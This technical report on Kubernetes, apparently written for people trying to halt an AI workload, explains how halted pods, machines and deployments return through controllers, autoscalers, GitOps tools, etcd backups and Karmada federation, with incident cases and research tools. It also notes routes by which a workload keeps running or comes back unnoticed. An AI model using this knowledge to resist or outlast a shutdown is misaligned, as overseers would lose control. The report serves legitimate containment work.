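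To regain access, OpenAI staff simultaneously reduced the size of clusters so that fewer nodes sent requests, blocked network access to the Kubernetes administration interface so that new requests could not arrive, and gave the API servers more capacity. Together, these measures restored enough control to delete the service. Some clusters remained impaired afterward because many services tried to download what they needed at the same time.

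In Kubernetes 1.37, an API server that is rebuilding its cache now rejects excess requests with an instruction to retry later, which keeps those requests from overwhelming etcd. This could make a restart safer, but it does not guarantee that staff can reach an API server under the kind of load that OpenAI's servers had.

The telemetry service is the most relevant example for someone trying to halt a workload, because it kept running on thousands of nodes while the control plane was unavailable, even though staff urgently wanted to stop it. OpenAI's user-facing services failed only because they relied on cluster DNS. A program that contacts an outside server at a fixed IP address could have kept working.

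A responder who deliberately switches off the control plane puts herself in the same position. Doing so usefully freezes replacement across nodes, but it also removes the usual means of stopping workloads that are already running, so she has to work through the nodes one by one. After its outage, OpenAI instead planned emergency "break-glass" access so that its engineers could reach the API servers in any circumstances.

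## What happens when whole machines are switched off?

Switching off a machine stops everything running on it, including the kubelet and any static pods, and works even when the API server is unreachable. With default settings, Kubernetes starts replacements for most of the lost pods on other nodes about six minutes later. If the machine belongs to a cloud instance group, the cloud provider may replace it too.

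### The six minutes after a power cut

Suppose the node that runs one of the engineer's three web servers loses power. The control plane detects this only indirectly, when it stops receiving the node's heartbeats, the regular signals each kubelet sends to show that its node is working.

The kubelet sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds by renewing a small record, the node's lease, according to Kubernetes' *Node Status*. The node controller, part of the controller manager, checks each node every 5 seconds, as Kubernetes' *Nodes* explains. After 50 seconds without a heartbeat, it changes the node's Ready condition to Unknown and adds a taint, a mark that repels pods. A toleration is a pod setting that lets the pod ignore a taint, permanently or for a set time. Kubernetes' *Taints and Tolerations* says that every pod gets a 300-second toleration for unreachable nodes unless its description sets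 a different one.

| Time since the power cut | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | All containers on the node end |
| 40 to 55 seconds | The node controller marks the node Unknown and adds the taint |
| 5 min 40 s to 5 min 55 s | The toleration runs out, and Kubernetes marks the pod for deletion |
| Moments later | The ReplicaSet controller creates a new pod, and the scheduler picks another node |
| About 6 minutes | The replacement web server is ready |

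The times are ranges because the last heartbeat may have come up to 10 seconds before the power failed, and the next check may be up to 5 seconds away. A large AI model that takes ten minutes to load would be running again after about 16 minutes.

Some guides still use the older 40-second grace period, the default in Kubernetes' *KEP-589*. SUSE's *Node Failure Management* rounds the figures to one minute before the node shows as NotReady and about five minutes before its pods change state.

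The pod's author sets the toleration, which accounts for most of the wait. One Kubernetes example uses 6,000 seconds (100 minutes) for a program that keeps a lot of data on its node. An author who wants the workload back quickly can set the toleration to a few seconds.

If the power comes back before the toleration runs out, Kubernetes removes the taint and leaves the pod on the same machine. The kubelet then restarts the pod's containers, so a brief power cut only restarts the program.

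A separate component, the taint eviction controller, deletes the pods when their tolerations expire. It became stable in version 1.34 (Kubernetes, 2025). Staff can turn it off without stopping the rest of the controller manager. If they do, pods on dead nodes stay assigned to those nodes.

The way a responder switches a machine off also affects the wait:

- In an orderly shutdown, the kubelet can end the node's pods before the machine stops. Kubernetes' *Node Shutdowns* notes that staff have to set two grace periods for this, both zero by default. The ReplicaSet controller doesn't count the ended pods as active, so replacements start within seconds.
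- If the responder deletes a cloud virtual machine, a controller finds that the provider no longer lists it and deletes the Node object, the cluster's record of that machine. The pods assigned to the node then disappear from the records too, usually well before five minutes have passed.
- If she only shuts the virtual machine down, the Node object stays. The same controller adds a taint that keeps new pods away, according to the code's documentation on pkg.go.dev, and the existing pods wait out their toleration.

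Cutting the power therefore usually gives a responder a few more minutes than shutting the machine down carefully.

### StatefulSets and unreachable nodes

Missing heartbeats don't prove that a node's containers have stopped. Heartbeats stop reaching the control plane after either a power failure or a broken network connection, but the containers can keep running if only the connection is broken. They also keep running when someone stops the kubelet.

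For a Deployment, the ReplicaSet controller starts a replacement anyway. A responder who isolates a suspicious node by blocking its connection to the control plane may therefore have an extra copy of the program six minutes later. When the connection returns, the kubelet receives the deletion and stops the old copy.

If two databases both run as db-0 and write to the same records, they can corrupt the data. A StatefulSet's controller therefore waits for the old db-0 to go before creating a new one, a rule that Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods* calls "at most one". Normally the kubelet has to confirm that the old program has ended. It can't do this on a machine without power, so db-0 can remain in the Terminating state indefinitely.

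The old Pod object goes away if the node comes back and its kubelet finishes the deletion, if someone deletes the Node object, or if someone force-deletes the pod without waiting for the kubelet's confirmation. Kubernetes' *KEP-2268* proposed a way to release all of a node's pods together. After checking that the machine is off, staff add an "out-of-service" taint to the node, and Kubernetes then force-deletes the pods and detaches their storage. The feature has been stable since version 1.28.

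Force deletion is risky for a responder because it removes the pod's record whether or not the program has stopped. *Debugging Forever Terminating Pods in Kubernetes* (2025) describes a pod serving a Llama 3 language model on an unreachable node. The ordinary delete command hung while it waited for the kubelet, and only force deletion cleared the pod from the list. If the node had only lost its connection, the model could have kept running without appearing in kubectl.

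Storage can also delay a Deployment. Some disks can attach to only one node at a time, so a replacement pod that needs such a disk can't start while the disk is still attached to the dead node. By default, Kubernetes forces the disk to detach once a pod's deletion has failed for six minutes, provided the node is still unhealthy. The replacement pod then starts roughly 12 minutes after the power cut.

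DaemonSet pods tolerate unreachable nodes without a time limit, so Kubernetes never evicts them for this reason. They start again when the machine does.

Powering off a machine does not permanently halt a StatefulSet pod such as db-0, though the pod may stay down for days. The StatefulSet still specifies db-0 and its controller is still active, so db-0 can start elsewhere as soon as a person or program deletes the machine's Node object. Software that replaces broken machines often deletes this object.

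### How the machines themselves come back

Replacement pods need room on the remaining nodes. If there is none, they stay Pending. Cluster Autoscaler, a Kubernetes add-on that changes the number of machines, looks for pods in this condition:

1. The scheduler finds no node with enough room and marks the pod as unschedulable.
2. Cluster Autoscaler, which by default looks for such pods every 10 seconds, simulates adding a machine from each available group to see whether the pod would fit.
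3. It chooses a group and asks the cloud provider to increase its size.
4. The provider starts a virtual machine, whose kubelet registers with the cluster, and the scheduler places the pod there.

Karpenter, an open-source tool that AWS started, also reacts to pods that no node can take. It selects a suitable type of machine and requests one directly, without changing the size of an instance group. Karpenter may therefore keep adding machines even after a responder freezes every instance group.

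Neither tool creates pods, so if the responder deletes the Deployment, no new pods wait for room, and both tools usually remove the empty machines after a while. If she removes machines but leaves the Deployment, its pods can cause the tools to add more machines.

Cloud instance groups count virtual machines or check their health, and they replace a missing machine even if no pod needs it. Cluster API, a Kubernetes project for managing clusters, treats machines much as Kubernetes treats pods. It stores a record for each machine, and a MachineSet keeps the number of machines constant. If a machine's node has been unready for too long, Cluster API's health checks can delete the machine's record, and the MachineSet controller then creates another.

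| System | What triggers it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster Autoscaler | A pod that no node can take | Increases the size of a machine group |
| Karpenter | A pod that no node can take | Orders a machine directly |
| AWS Auto Scaling group | A virtual machine that stops, terminates or fails a health check | Launches another from the group's template |
| Google managed instance group | A virtual machine that stops or disappears without the group's involvement, or fails an optional health check | Restores or recreates it |
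| Azure scale set | A failed application health check, if automatic repair is on | Replaces, reinstalls or restarts the virtual machine |
| Cluster API health check | A node that stays unready beyond a set time | Deletes the machine so that its controller creates another |

Whether a machine comes back can depend on the command a responder uses to switch it off. On AWS, a group treats a stopped virtual machine as unhealthy and replaces it. The command for terminating a machine in a group has an option that also lowers the desired capacity. On Google Cloud, deleting a machine through its group reduces the target size, but if the responder deletes it as an ordinary virtual machine, the group recreates it. On Azure, deleting a machine from a scale set reduces the set's instance count.

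Software that replaces broken machines can also replace working ones. *Mutiny! How does Kubernetes fail, and what can we do about it?* (Barletta, Cinque and colleagues, 2024) analysed 81 reported Kubernetes failures, 15 of them outages across a whole cluster. In one, a timeout during startup made the API server intermittently unavailable, so kubelets couldn't report the condition of their nodes. Google Kubernetes Engine's autoscaler then deleted and recreated many nodes that were running their applications correctly. Companies chose which failures to publish, so the count doesn't show how common such events are. But the case shows that a responder who cuts off the API server may trigger machine replacement, even though Kubernetes itself can no longer replace pods.

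### Scaling with load

Reducing the number of copies can fail for another reason. The Horizontal Pod Autoscaler changes a workload's number of replicas according to a measurement such as processor use. It runs every 15 seconds by default and applies this formula from Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*:

```
desired = ceil(current × metric / target)
```

Here current is the present number of replicas, metric is their average use, target is the average that staff want, and ceil rounds up to a whole number. If use is double the target, the autoscaler doubles the number of replicas.

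Suppose a Deployment has 10 replicas, each using 60% of the processor time it requests, and the autoscaler's target is also 60%. If staff cut the Deployment to 5 replicas, each handles twice the work, so use rises to 120% of the request, provided the pods' limits allow it. On its next pass, the autoscaler computes ceil(5 × 120/60) = 10 and restores the original number.

The size of the cut makes no difference to the answer. If the total work is W and staff leave m replicas, average use becomes W/m, and m cancels out:

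```
desired = ceil(m × (W / m) / target) = ceil(W / target)
```

In the example, W is 10 × 60 = 600, so the autoscaler scales up to 10 replicas whether staff leave five or two. Starting from two takes slightly longer because, by default, the autoscaler can only double the number of pods or add four, whichever is more, in each 15-second period.

This calculation assumes that the work stays constant and that the copies can use enough processor time for their usage to reflect the full load. If each copy can't exceed 100%, the autoscaler's first pass after a cut to five copies gives ceil(5 × 100/60) = 9, which is still close to the original number. If users give up, the total load falls and the autoscaler settles on fewer copies.

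Very small cuts can last because the autoscaler does nothing when the ratio of metric to target is within 0.1 of 1. If 100 replicas are running at a target of 60% use and staff cut them to 95, use rises to about 63%, a ratio of 1.05, and the number stays at 95. Version 1.33 introduced an experimental setting for changing this tolerance, according to Kubernetes (2025).

Cutting off the workload's incoming requests leads the autoscaler to remove replicas without replacing them, but only down to the minimum that staff configured, normally at least one. Setting the Deployment to zero replicas suspends the autoscaler.

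Unlike the ReplicaSet controller, the autoscaler changes the desired number of replicas. The Deployment then specifies 10 again, and a responder who looks only at that record might think a colleague had reversed her change.

### Brakes on eviction and repair

A network fault can make hundreds of healthy nodes appear dead. If Kubernetes replaced all their pods at once, it could overload the nodes that were still reachable, so the node controller limits how fast it evicts pods.

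Normally the controller starts evicting pods from at most one node every 10 seconds. The rate can change in each availability zone, a part of a cloud region that can fail separately from the others. When at least three nodes and at least 55% of the nodes in a zone are unhealthy, eviction there slows to one node every 100 seconds, or stops if the cluster has 50 nodes or fewer. If every node in one zone is unhealthy, the normal rate applies, because the purpose of having several zones is to let work move out of a failed one. If every node in every zone is unhealthy, the controller treats the problem as a lost connection and evicts nothing.

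Consider a cluster of 600 nodes, with 200 in each of three zones. A responder switches off machines in one zone, or in all of them:

| Machines switched off | Eviction rate | Time to work through them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 in one zone (50%) | One node per 10 seconds | About 17 minutes |
| 120 in one zone (60%) | One node per 100 seconds | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| All 200 in one zone | One node per 10 seconds | About 33 minutes |
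| All 600 | None | No eviction |

The usual six minutes must be added to these times. Switching off 120 machines delays the last replacements far longer than switching off all 200, so a responder can't assume that switching off more machines will delay them longer.

In a small cluster, this brake can keep pods down indefinitely. Suppose a cluster has four nodes in one zone, the engineer's three web servers run on three of them, and the responder cuts power to those three nodes. Three-quarters of the zone is unhealthy, so eviction stops and no web server runs. But the brake applies only to automatic eviction. If the responder then tidies up by deleting the three missing pods with kubectl, the ReplicaSet controller creates three new ones, which may all start on the surviving node within seconds.

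It also ends when enough nodes recover or new ones join the cluster. If a cloud instance group replaces the three dead machines, the share of unhealthy nodes falls. Deleting the old virtual machines also removes their Node objects, which releases the pods without waiting for eviction.

Machine replacement has its own limits. Azure repairs at most 5% of a scale set's machines at a time. Cluster Autoscaler stops acting when more than 45% of nodes are unready, unless that amounts to three nodes or fewer. Cluster API lets staff set the share of unhealthy machines above which its health check stops replacing them. Karpenter's optional repair feature pauses when more than 20% of the nodes in a pool are unhealthy. A responder may reach these thresholds by switching off half a cluster, but rarely by switching off a single machine.

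Instance groups and Karpenter's pools can also have a maximum size, and cloud providers limit how many machines each customer can run. These limits slow the workload's return only if it was already running near them. A group with a maximum of 100 machines and a desired size of 80 can replace all 80.

A shortage of accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models, may be the biggest obstacle to AI workloads coming back. After a responder releases a group's accelerator machines, another customer may take them, and the provider may have no more for hours or days. The group keeps trying to launch replacements in the meantime. AWS may suspend launches for a group that has tried for more than a day without success, but a responder can't count on that.

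None of these obstacles halts the workload, because its pods are still pending and its controllers are still active. If the responder stops a different AI job to free its accelerators, the scheduler may give them to the workload she was trying to keep stopped.

### Controllers that work against each other

Responders often stop a workload by changing one controller's settings while other controllers keep acting on the same pods and nodes. Liu and colleagues built Kivi, the verification tool that reproduced the endless eviction cycle described earlier, to find conflicts between controllers before they occur in a real cluster. They collected 16 failures from incident reports, conference talks and Kubernetes documentation, then tested Kivi on eight of them.

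Kivi uses the model checker SPIN, a program that explores the possible orders in which several processes can act. Liu and colleagues wrote simplified models of six controllers: the combined Deployment and ReplicaSet controllers, the scheduler, the descheduler, the Horizontal Pod Autoscaler, the kubelet and the node controller. They added events such as node failures, maintenance and changes in processor use. A user supplies a cluster's configuration and a condition that should hold, such as a minimum number of pods. If SPIN finds a sequence that breaks the condition, Kivi reports it.

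The number of possible sequences grows enormously with cluster size. Kivi therefore starts with the smallest cluster that makes sense and adds nodes and pods until it finds a violation or reaches a limit. Liu and colleagues set this limit at six nodes and six pods per node, double the largest values their eight cases needed.

Two of the cases matter most for someone trying to stop a workload. In one, a taint caused Kubernetes to evict pods from a node, but the pods' description named that node. Naming a node bypasses the scheduler, which would otherwise have kept new pods off the tainted node. Each time Kubernetes evicted a pod, the ReplicaSet controller created another for the same node. This loop needed only one node and one pod. A responder who taints a node to clear it could start the same loop.

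In the other, pods used a lot of processor time while starting. The Horizontal Pod Autoscaler treated this as heavy demand and raised the number of replicas to the maximum. The original report involved more than 150 pods, but Kivi reproduced the problem with one node and three pods. Repeatedly killing pods like these might also raise their number, since every replacement goes through the same startup. The autoscaler's settings for new pods can reduce this effect.

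Kivi found the correct violation in all eight cases and reported none in versions that Liu and colleagues had fixed. Most checks took less than 100 seconds, and all took less than 25 minutes. Without the gradual increase in size, three representative cases took more than 10,000 seconds on clusters of 50 nodes or fewer.

Liu and colleagues also reproduced seven of the cases in an emulated Kubernetes cluster and compared the sequence of actions with Kivi's. Five matched completely. The startup case had the lowest match, 81.6%, partly because the model left out the real autoscaler's delay before reducing replicas. Kivi also exposed two bugs in the descheduler, and the descheduler's maintainers confirmed one of them.

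These results are good evidence that Kivi models the eight failures accurately, but weaker evidence that it would catch new ones, because the size limit came from the same eight cases. Kivi also leaves out Cluster Autoscaler and cloud instance groups, so it can't check whether replacement machines would undo a shutdown.

Given the small sizes involved, staff could still rehearse a shutdown on a test cluster with a few nodes and expect many conflicts between controllers to appear there. A successful rehearsal wouldn't rule out problems at full scale, though. OpenAI's telemetry service passed its trial on a test cluster the day before it overwhelmed large clusters.

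## Where is the desired state kept, and what can write it back?

There are usually several copies of a workload's desired state. Besides the Deployment in the cluster's data store, there may be a file in a code repository, a record in an infrastructure tool and backups. Any of these can restore what a responder deletes from the cluster, sometimes within seconds and sometimes weeks later.

### From a Git repository to a pod

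Suppose the engineer now saves her file in a Git repository instead of submitting it to the control plane herself. The repository keeps a history of every change to its files. A deployment tool reads the file from the repository and sends its contents to the API server. Engineers call this practice GitOps, and Argo CD and Flux are two common tools for it.

The file now describes a custom resource, a kind of object that staff have added to Kubernetes. Here they have named it WebApp. An operator reads the WebApp object and creates a Deployment from it, and the built-in controllers do the rest:

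```
file in Git
  └─ deployment tool  →  WebApp object
       └─ operator  →  Deployment
            └─ Deployment controller  →  ReplicaSet
                 └─ ReplicaSet controller  →  pods
```

Spotify manages caches and cloud services through custom resources, which operators reconcile continually. It runs this system on dedicated clusters, so the operator that recreates a deleted resource may not be in the cluster a responder is searching.

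### Deleting at each level

How quickly something returns depends on the level at which the responder deletes it. The table gives the time until the deleted object is back. The pods return after the lower-level controllers have run.

| Deleted | What restores it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| A pod | ReplicaSet controller | Seconds |
| The ReplicaSet | Deployment controller | Seconds |
| The Deployment | The operator | Usually seconds, if the operator watches Deployments |
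| The WebApp object | Argo CD, self-healing on | About 5 seconds |
| The WebApp object | Argo CD, self-healing off | Up to about 3 minutes after the next commit |
| The WebApp object | Flux | At its next pass, up to 10 minutes or an hour in Flux's examples |
| The file in Git | Whoever commits it again | No fixed time |

According to Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy*, changes to the live cluster don't trigger a synchronisation unless staff turn on self-healing, which makes Argo CD try to synchronise again after five seconds. Without self-healing, Argo CD synchronises automatically only once for each combination of commit (a saved set of changes) and application settings, so a deleted WebApp can stay deleted until someone makes another commit. Argo CD checks for new commits every 120 seconds, plus a random delay of up to 60 seconds.

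That commit may be unrelated to the web server, because any change to the repository produces a new commit identifier. The WebApp could be gone for two weeks and return three minutes after a colleague fixes a typo in another file.

Flux reapplies the repository's contents at an interval set in its *Kustomization*, correcting any difference it finds. The interval must be at least 60 seconds. One example uses ten minutes, and another, meant for production, uses an hour. Flux also applies a new commit as soon as it has fetched it.

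With an hourly interval and no new commits, a WebApp deleted at a random moment stays deleted for half an hour on average. A responder who deletes it and watches for ten minutes has a one-in-six chance (10/60) of seeing it return. Otherwise, she sees an empty list and could easily conclude that the workload has halted.

Edits are reversed just as deletions are. If she sets the Deployment to zero replicas, the operator can change the number back to three. If she changes the WebApp instead, the operator carries out the change, but Flux overwrites her edit on its next pass.

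Deleting the file in Git may leave the web servers running. Both tools have a setting called pruning, which removes an object from the cluster once its description is gone from Git. Argo CD leaves pruning off by default to guard against accidents. Even with pruning on, it won't remove every object in an application unless staff have also allowed the application to be empty. Flux makes staff choose whether to prune when they set it up. With pruning off, the responder has to delete the WebApp as well as the file.

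The deployment tool's own settings can also come from further upstream. Flux keeps its instructions in an object called a Kustomization, which has a switch to suspend it. If staff keep that object in Git with the switch explicitly set to "false", Flux can overwrite a responder's manual suspension. In Argo CD, an ApplicationSet generates and manages many similar applications. Turning off automatic synchronisation in the settings of one of those applications has no effect.

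### The upstream rule

All these cases follow one rule, which is easiest to state as a graph. Draw a point for each stored description and for the running instances. If a controller or other program reads description X and creates or rewrites Y, draw an arrow from X to Y and label it with that program, the writer. Then, after a deletion:

```
returns(Y) = some arrow X → Y exists such that
               its writer is active, and
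               X still specifies Y, or returns(X)
```

The last condition covers an upstream description that is itself about to be restored. A deletion lasts only if everything upstream is changed or inactive. A writer is inactive only if it won't run again until someone deliberately turns it back on, so a program that runs on the first of every month is still active between runs.

If the responder deletes both the WebApp and the Deployment while Flux is running, Flux recreates the WebApp from the file in Git, which brings back the Deployment. If she suspends Flux first, both stay deleted until someone resumes it. If she also removes the file from Git, they stay deleted even after Flux resumes.

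She doesn't have to stop every program in the graph. Once the file and the WebApp are gone, she can leave the operator running, because it has nothing left to create the Deployment from. This matters because the same operator may manage hundreds of other workloads.

Real graphs have branches, however. A Horizontal Pod Autoscaler may write to the same Deployment as the operator, and an old script may still create a second copy under another name. Any path left unblocked can still bring the workload back, and applying the rule won't uncover a path missing from the graph.

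### Finding the writer

Three kinds of record help staff draw the graph. Owner references lead from a pod up to its ReplicaSet, its Deployment and, if the operator sets them, the WebApp, where they usually end. Flux's inventory of every object it has applied can then connect the WebApp to Git. An optional setting also marks each object with the path of its source file.

Field-management records are more detailed. Kubernetes stores in each object the names of the programs that set its fields, so a responder can check which one last set the number of replicas. But programs choose these names themselves. The Flux project even tells users to run kubectl under the name "flux-client-side-apply" if they want Flux to preserve fields they add by hand, so a colleague's manual change can appear in the records as Flux's work.

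An audit log is harder to falsify in this way. If staff have turned it on, the API server records requests along with the account, the time and the network address. *How to Not Destroy Your Kubernetes Clusters* (Ding, 2022) describes an incident on a cluster of 2,000 nodes and 30,000 pods, in which something was deleting the objects that route traffic to applications. Staff declared an emergency at 17:20. By 17:30 they had found from the audit logs that every deletion came from one IP address, which belonged to a custom load-balancer operator. Staff can search the logs in the same way to find a program that keeps creating objects.

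These records all describe past writes, so they can miss a writer that hasn't acted yet or hasn't acted recently:

- A deployment pipeline runs a series of steps when someone changes the code, and may apply files from outside the cluster. It leaves no owner reference, and the audit log may show only an account that many pipelines share.
- A scheduled job may have written to the cluster so long ago that the log no longer covers it.
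- An infrastructure-as-code tool such as Terraform builds clusters and machines from files when a person or pipeline runs it. It can recreate an entire cluster, along with any workloads in those files, and the new cluster starts with an empty audit log.
- A backup is an ordinary file until someone restores it.

Deleting an object also deletes its owner references and field-management records. A responder who wants to trace a Deployment should save a copy before deleting it. Otherwise, she may have only the audit log to work from when the Deployment returns.

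Finding pipelines and scheduled jobs means searching outside the cluster, through repositories, job schedules and the list of accounts allowed to create workloads. The account list is probably the best place to start because it includes accounts that have never used that permission.

### Restored backups of etcd

A backup of etcd contains every Kubernetes object that existed at the time. The Kubernetes documentation recommends regular backups in case a cluster loses all its control-plane nodes. To restore a backup, staff stop every API server, restore the data on every etcd machine and start the API servers again. They should then restart the scheduler, the controller manager and the kubelets so that none of them relies on old data.

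Suppose a cluster makes a backup at 2 am each day, and a responder halts a workload at 10 am on Monday, leaving no definition of it in Git and no active writer. At 1 am on Tuesday the control plane fails, and staff restore Monday's backup, which predates the halt. The restore puts the WebApp and the Deployment back in the store, so the controllers start the workload again.

The risk lasts as long as anyone keeps a backup from before the halt. Some tools also make extra copies. According to kOps' *Etcd*, clusters built with kOps are backed up periodically and before any modification, and the backups go to object storage outside the cluster. Staff can also restore from an old etcd data directory left on a machine's disk, so deleting the backup files may not remove every copy.

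The documentation for OKD, the community version of Red Hat's Kubernetes platform, describes restoring etcd as destructive and a last resort, because it "effectively takes a cluster back in time". But one reason it gives for restoring is that an administrator has deleted something critical. A colleague who doesn't know about the halt might think that is what happened to the missing workload.

A restore can also disrupt controllers, because an old snapshot makes the revision numbers they follow go backwards. etcd's *Disaster recovery* warns that controllers' local caches may then fail to refresh, with unpredictable results. It recommends raising the revision number during the restore, for example by a billion, which is enough for a week-old snapshot at up to 1,500 writes per second. Another option ends the controllers' watches and forces them to read everything again. Without these precautions,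 some controllers could work from the restored state and others from the state before it.

### "Mutiny!": faults in the stored state

Controllers carry out whatever the store contains, so a single wrong value can do a lot of damage. Barletta and colleagues measured this with Mutiny, a tool they built to alter data on its way from the API server to etcd. They used it 8,782 times on a test cluster with one control-plane node and four worker nodes.

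Each experiment started with a new cluster and introduced one fault. Some faults flipped a single bit, which might change one letter of a name. Others replaced a value with an extreme or wrong one, such as zero or an empty string, and the rest dropped a message so that an update never reached the store. During each experiment, the cluster was creating Deployments, adding replicas or moving pods off a failed node, while a client program sent a small web application 20 requests a second. The researchers compared the results with 100 fault-free runs of each task.

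| Most serious effect on the cluster | Share of injections |
|---|---|
| None | 67.8% |
| Pods started late or restarted | 1.2% |
| Too few pods or resources | 9.4% |
| Too many pods or resources | 14.8% |
| Network problems in some services | 3.6% |
| Stall: the cluster could no longer react properly to changes | 2.8% |
| Outage across the cluster | 0.4% |

Stalls and outages together make up 3.2%, or 282 experiments. This figure doesn't estimate how often real clusters fail, because Barletta and colleagues chose which fields to alter and ran extra experiments on those they found dangerous. The cluster was also small and its applications simple. The experiments show that one bad value can cause a stall or an outage, and the tool could reproduce the errors behind 54 of the 81 real failures in the survey.

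The most dangerous fields were those that connect objects to each other, such as labels, selectors and owner references. They accounted for 51% of the experiments that ended in a stall, an outage or an unreachable service. In one example, a flipped bit in a label stopped the controller from recognising a DaemonSet's pods, so it endlessly created new ones that it couldn't recognise either. The new pods had high priority, so they pushed ordinary applications off the nodes. Eventually the pods' records could fill the control plane's disk and stall etcd.

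A similar failure happened in production at Reddit, where a Kubernetes upgrade changed the labels on some nodes. This broke the network across the cluster and took it down for 314 minutes.

Controllers can recover from crashes because all lasting state is in the store, but this also means that an error there can reach every component. Extra copies of etcd don't help, because they all hold the same wrong value. Barletta and colleagues repeated the 360 injections into critical fields on a cluster with three control-plane nodes, each with its own copy of etcd, and found no significant difference.

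Some faults had no effect because another component still held the right value and wrote it back. For instance, the kubelet corrected a pod's network address. When the researchers altered data already stored in etcd, the API server could overwrite their change from its cache at the next update. A responder who edits etcd directly to stop a workload might lose her change the same way.

In more than 85% of the experiments, the user received no error message, because the API server confirms only that it has accepted a request. When a fault corrupted the field that records which part of the cluster a Deployment belongs to, deleting the objects afterwards left a damaged Deployment that no longer appeared in any list. Kubernetes kept creating pods for it endlessly, and each one was already terminating. This fault is unusual, but it shows that an empty list of Deployments doesn't prove that none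 is active.

### Two accidental deletions

Redundancy protects a workload against losing instances or machines, but much less against a change to the description they all depend on, as a large Australian pension fund discovered in May 2024.

UniSuper had over 600,000 members and ran many of its systems in a Google private cloud, a set of virtual machines reserved for one customer. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the deletion to early 2023, when Google staff set up the private cloud with an internal tool and left one field blank. The system defaulted to a fixed one-year term, which nobody knew about, and automatically deleted the private cloud when the year ended. UniSuper got no warning because Google's system warned customers only about deletions they had requested.

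UniSuper and Google Cloud said in a joint statement (UniSuper, 2024) that UniSuper had duplicated its systems in two geographies to protect against outages, but the deletion covered both. Google later described them more precisely as two zones within one region. Either way, both copies belonged to the same private cloud, so they had the same expiry date.

Recovery took several days of round-the-clock work and involved hundreds of virtual machines, as well as databases and applications. Backups survived because the expiring record didn't control them. The joint statement credits backups with another provider. Google's account adds that backups in its own storage service, in the same region, also survived, and that these and third-party backup software were instrumental in the recovery.

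In *How Spotify Accidentally Deleted All Its Kube Clusters with No User Impact*, Xia (2019) describes accidentally deleting one of Spotify's three production Kubernetes clusters. The cluster had 50 nodes and ran dozens of workloads, and he had no way to stop the deletion once it began. Restoring it from backups took three and a quarter hours, partly because the scripts for creating clusters had bugs and couldn't resume after a failure.

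A month later, Spotify was moving its cluster definitions into Terraform to prevent this kind of accident. Test builds of proposed changes altered shared state without anyone realising, and staff merged two changes in the wrong order. They tried to recreate the missing cluster by merging the remaining change, but this failed for lack of permissions. Adding the permissions got it working but altered Terraform's view of the clusters, which led to further deletion. The incident lasted from 8 pm to 5 am. Afterwards, Spotify made its checks reject a proposed change if a trial run contained words such as "destroy".

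Listeners noticed nothing, because Spotify had advised its teams to move only some of each service's instances to Kubernetes. The rest ran on virtual machines. Once staff restarted the system that programs use to find each service, it listed only the virtual machines, and traffic went to them. One team had to create more virtual machines to handle the traffic.

Deleting every Kubernetes cluster at Spotify would therefore not have halted those services. Xia planned to run services in several clusters per region, so that losing any one cluster would matter less.

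## Can a workload return in another cluster?

A workload killed in one cluster can return in another if a program outside the first cluster stores its description and has permission to create it elsewhere. The usual arrangement is federation, in which a central control plane, the hub, stores the workload's description and rules about where it may run, and creates copies in several member clusters. Each member is a complete Kubernetes cluster with its own API server, data store and controllers, so the desired state exists both at the hub and in every member that runs the workload.

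### From the first federation to Karmada

The Kubernetes project has built two federation systems and abandoned both. The first appeared in version 1.3. Version 1.5 added kubefed, a command-line tool that made the system easier to set up (Kubernetes, 2016). The system never reached general availability, the stage at which the project considers a feature ready for production. The old instructions, Kubernetes' *Set up cluster federation kubefed*, now carry a warning against using it.

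Its replacement, KubeFed, let staff configure many clusters through a single set of APIs in one hosting cluster, as D2iQ's *Kubernetes Cluster Federation (KubeFed)* explains. The code last changed in March 2023 and is now archived, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

Karmada (Kubernetes Armada) is in active development in 2026. Jackson, in *Karmada Finally Brings Multicloud Control to Kubernetes*, attributes it to an Asian-led group of companies unhappy with KubeFed's stagnation. The first code dates from November 2020. In September 2026 Karmada reached graduated status, the highest maturity level at the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes. CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces Karmada Graduation* (2026) lists Bloomberg, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Trip.com among Karmada's users and AI training among its uses.

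Open Cluster Management, which Red Hat started, also has a hub, but an agent in each member cluster fetches the hub's instructions and applies them there. It normally gives every chosen cluster the whole workload rather than dividing the replicas. When a cluster stops reporting, the hub taints it. Placement rules that don't tolerate the taint then stop selecting that cluster, so workloads that follow those rules can move to another. Microsoft's Azure Kubernetes Fleet Manager offers a hub as a cloud service. Its taints keep new workloads off a cluster but don't evict the ones already there.

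### How Karmada places a workload

Suppose the engineer's company has joined three clusters to a Karmada hub. She submits her usual Deployment to the hub's API server, together with a PropagationPolicy, an object that selects workloads and specifies which clusters may run them. Karmada's scheduler chooses the clusters, and its controllers then create ordinary Kubernetes objects through the member clusters' API servers, according to Karmada's version 1.17 reference. Each member cluster's own controllers then create the ReplicaSet and the pods there, not at the hub.

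The policy also determines whether the replica count applies to each cluster or to all of them together. If its scheduling type is "Duplicated", every chosen cluster runs the full number, so a Deployment with 12 replicas becomes 36 pods across three clusters. If the type is "Divided", the clusters split the 12 replicas equally or by weight. In an example from Karmada's *Cluster Failover Process Analysis*, two clusters with weights of 1 and 2 split three replicas, so the first runs one pod and the second runs two.

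A policy can also name reserve clusters. Since version 1.18, Karmada can fill a company's own accelerator cluster first and send the remaining replicas to rented clusters in the cloud. A responder who removes machines from the first cluster may therefore find copies in the cloud after Karmada next schedules the workload.

### When a member cluster fails

Karmada's hub detects a failed member cluster in one of two ways. In push mode, the hub checks the member's API server directly and marks the cluster as not ready after the checks have failed for 30 seconds. In pull mode, an agent in the member reports to the hub, which marks the cluster's condition as unknown after 40 seconds without a report. Either way, the hub adds a "NoSchedule" taint to its record of the cluster. The taint keeps new workloads out but leaves existing ones assigned to the cluster.

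Moving existing workloads requires a stronger taint, "NoExecute", which Karmada no longer adds automatically. In older versions with failover turned on, a cluster got this taint after five minutes of being unhealthy, according to Karmada's documentation at the time. Karmada turned failover off by default in version 1.11.4 "to avoid unexpected incidents" (*CHANGELOG 1.11*). It removed the automatic taint in version 1.14, so staff have to add it by hand or write a rule, called a ClusterTaintPolicy, that adds it under conditions they choose.

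| Function | Default |
|---|---|
| Marking an unhealthy cluster and keeping new workloads out | On |
| Failover, the main switch | Off |
| Evicting workloads from clusters with a NoExecute taint | Off |
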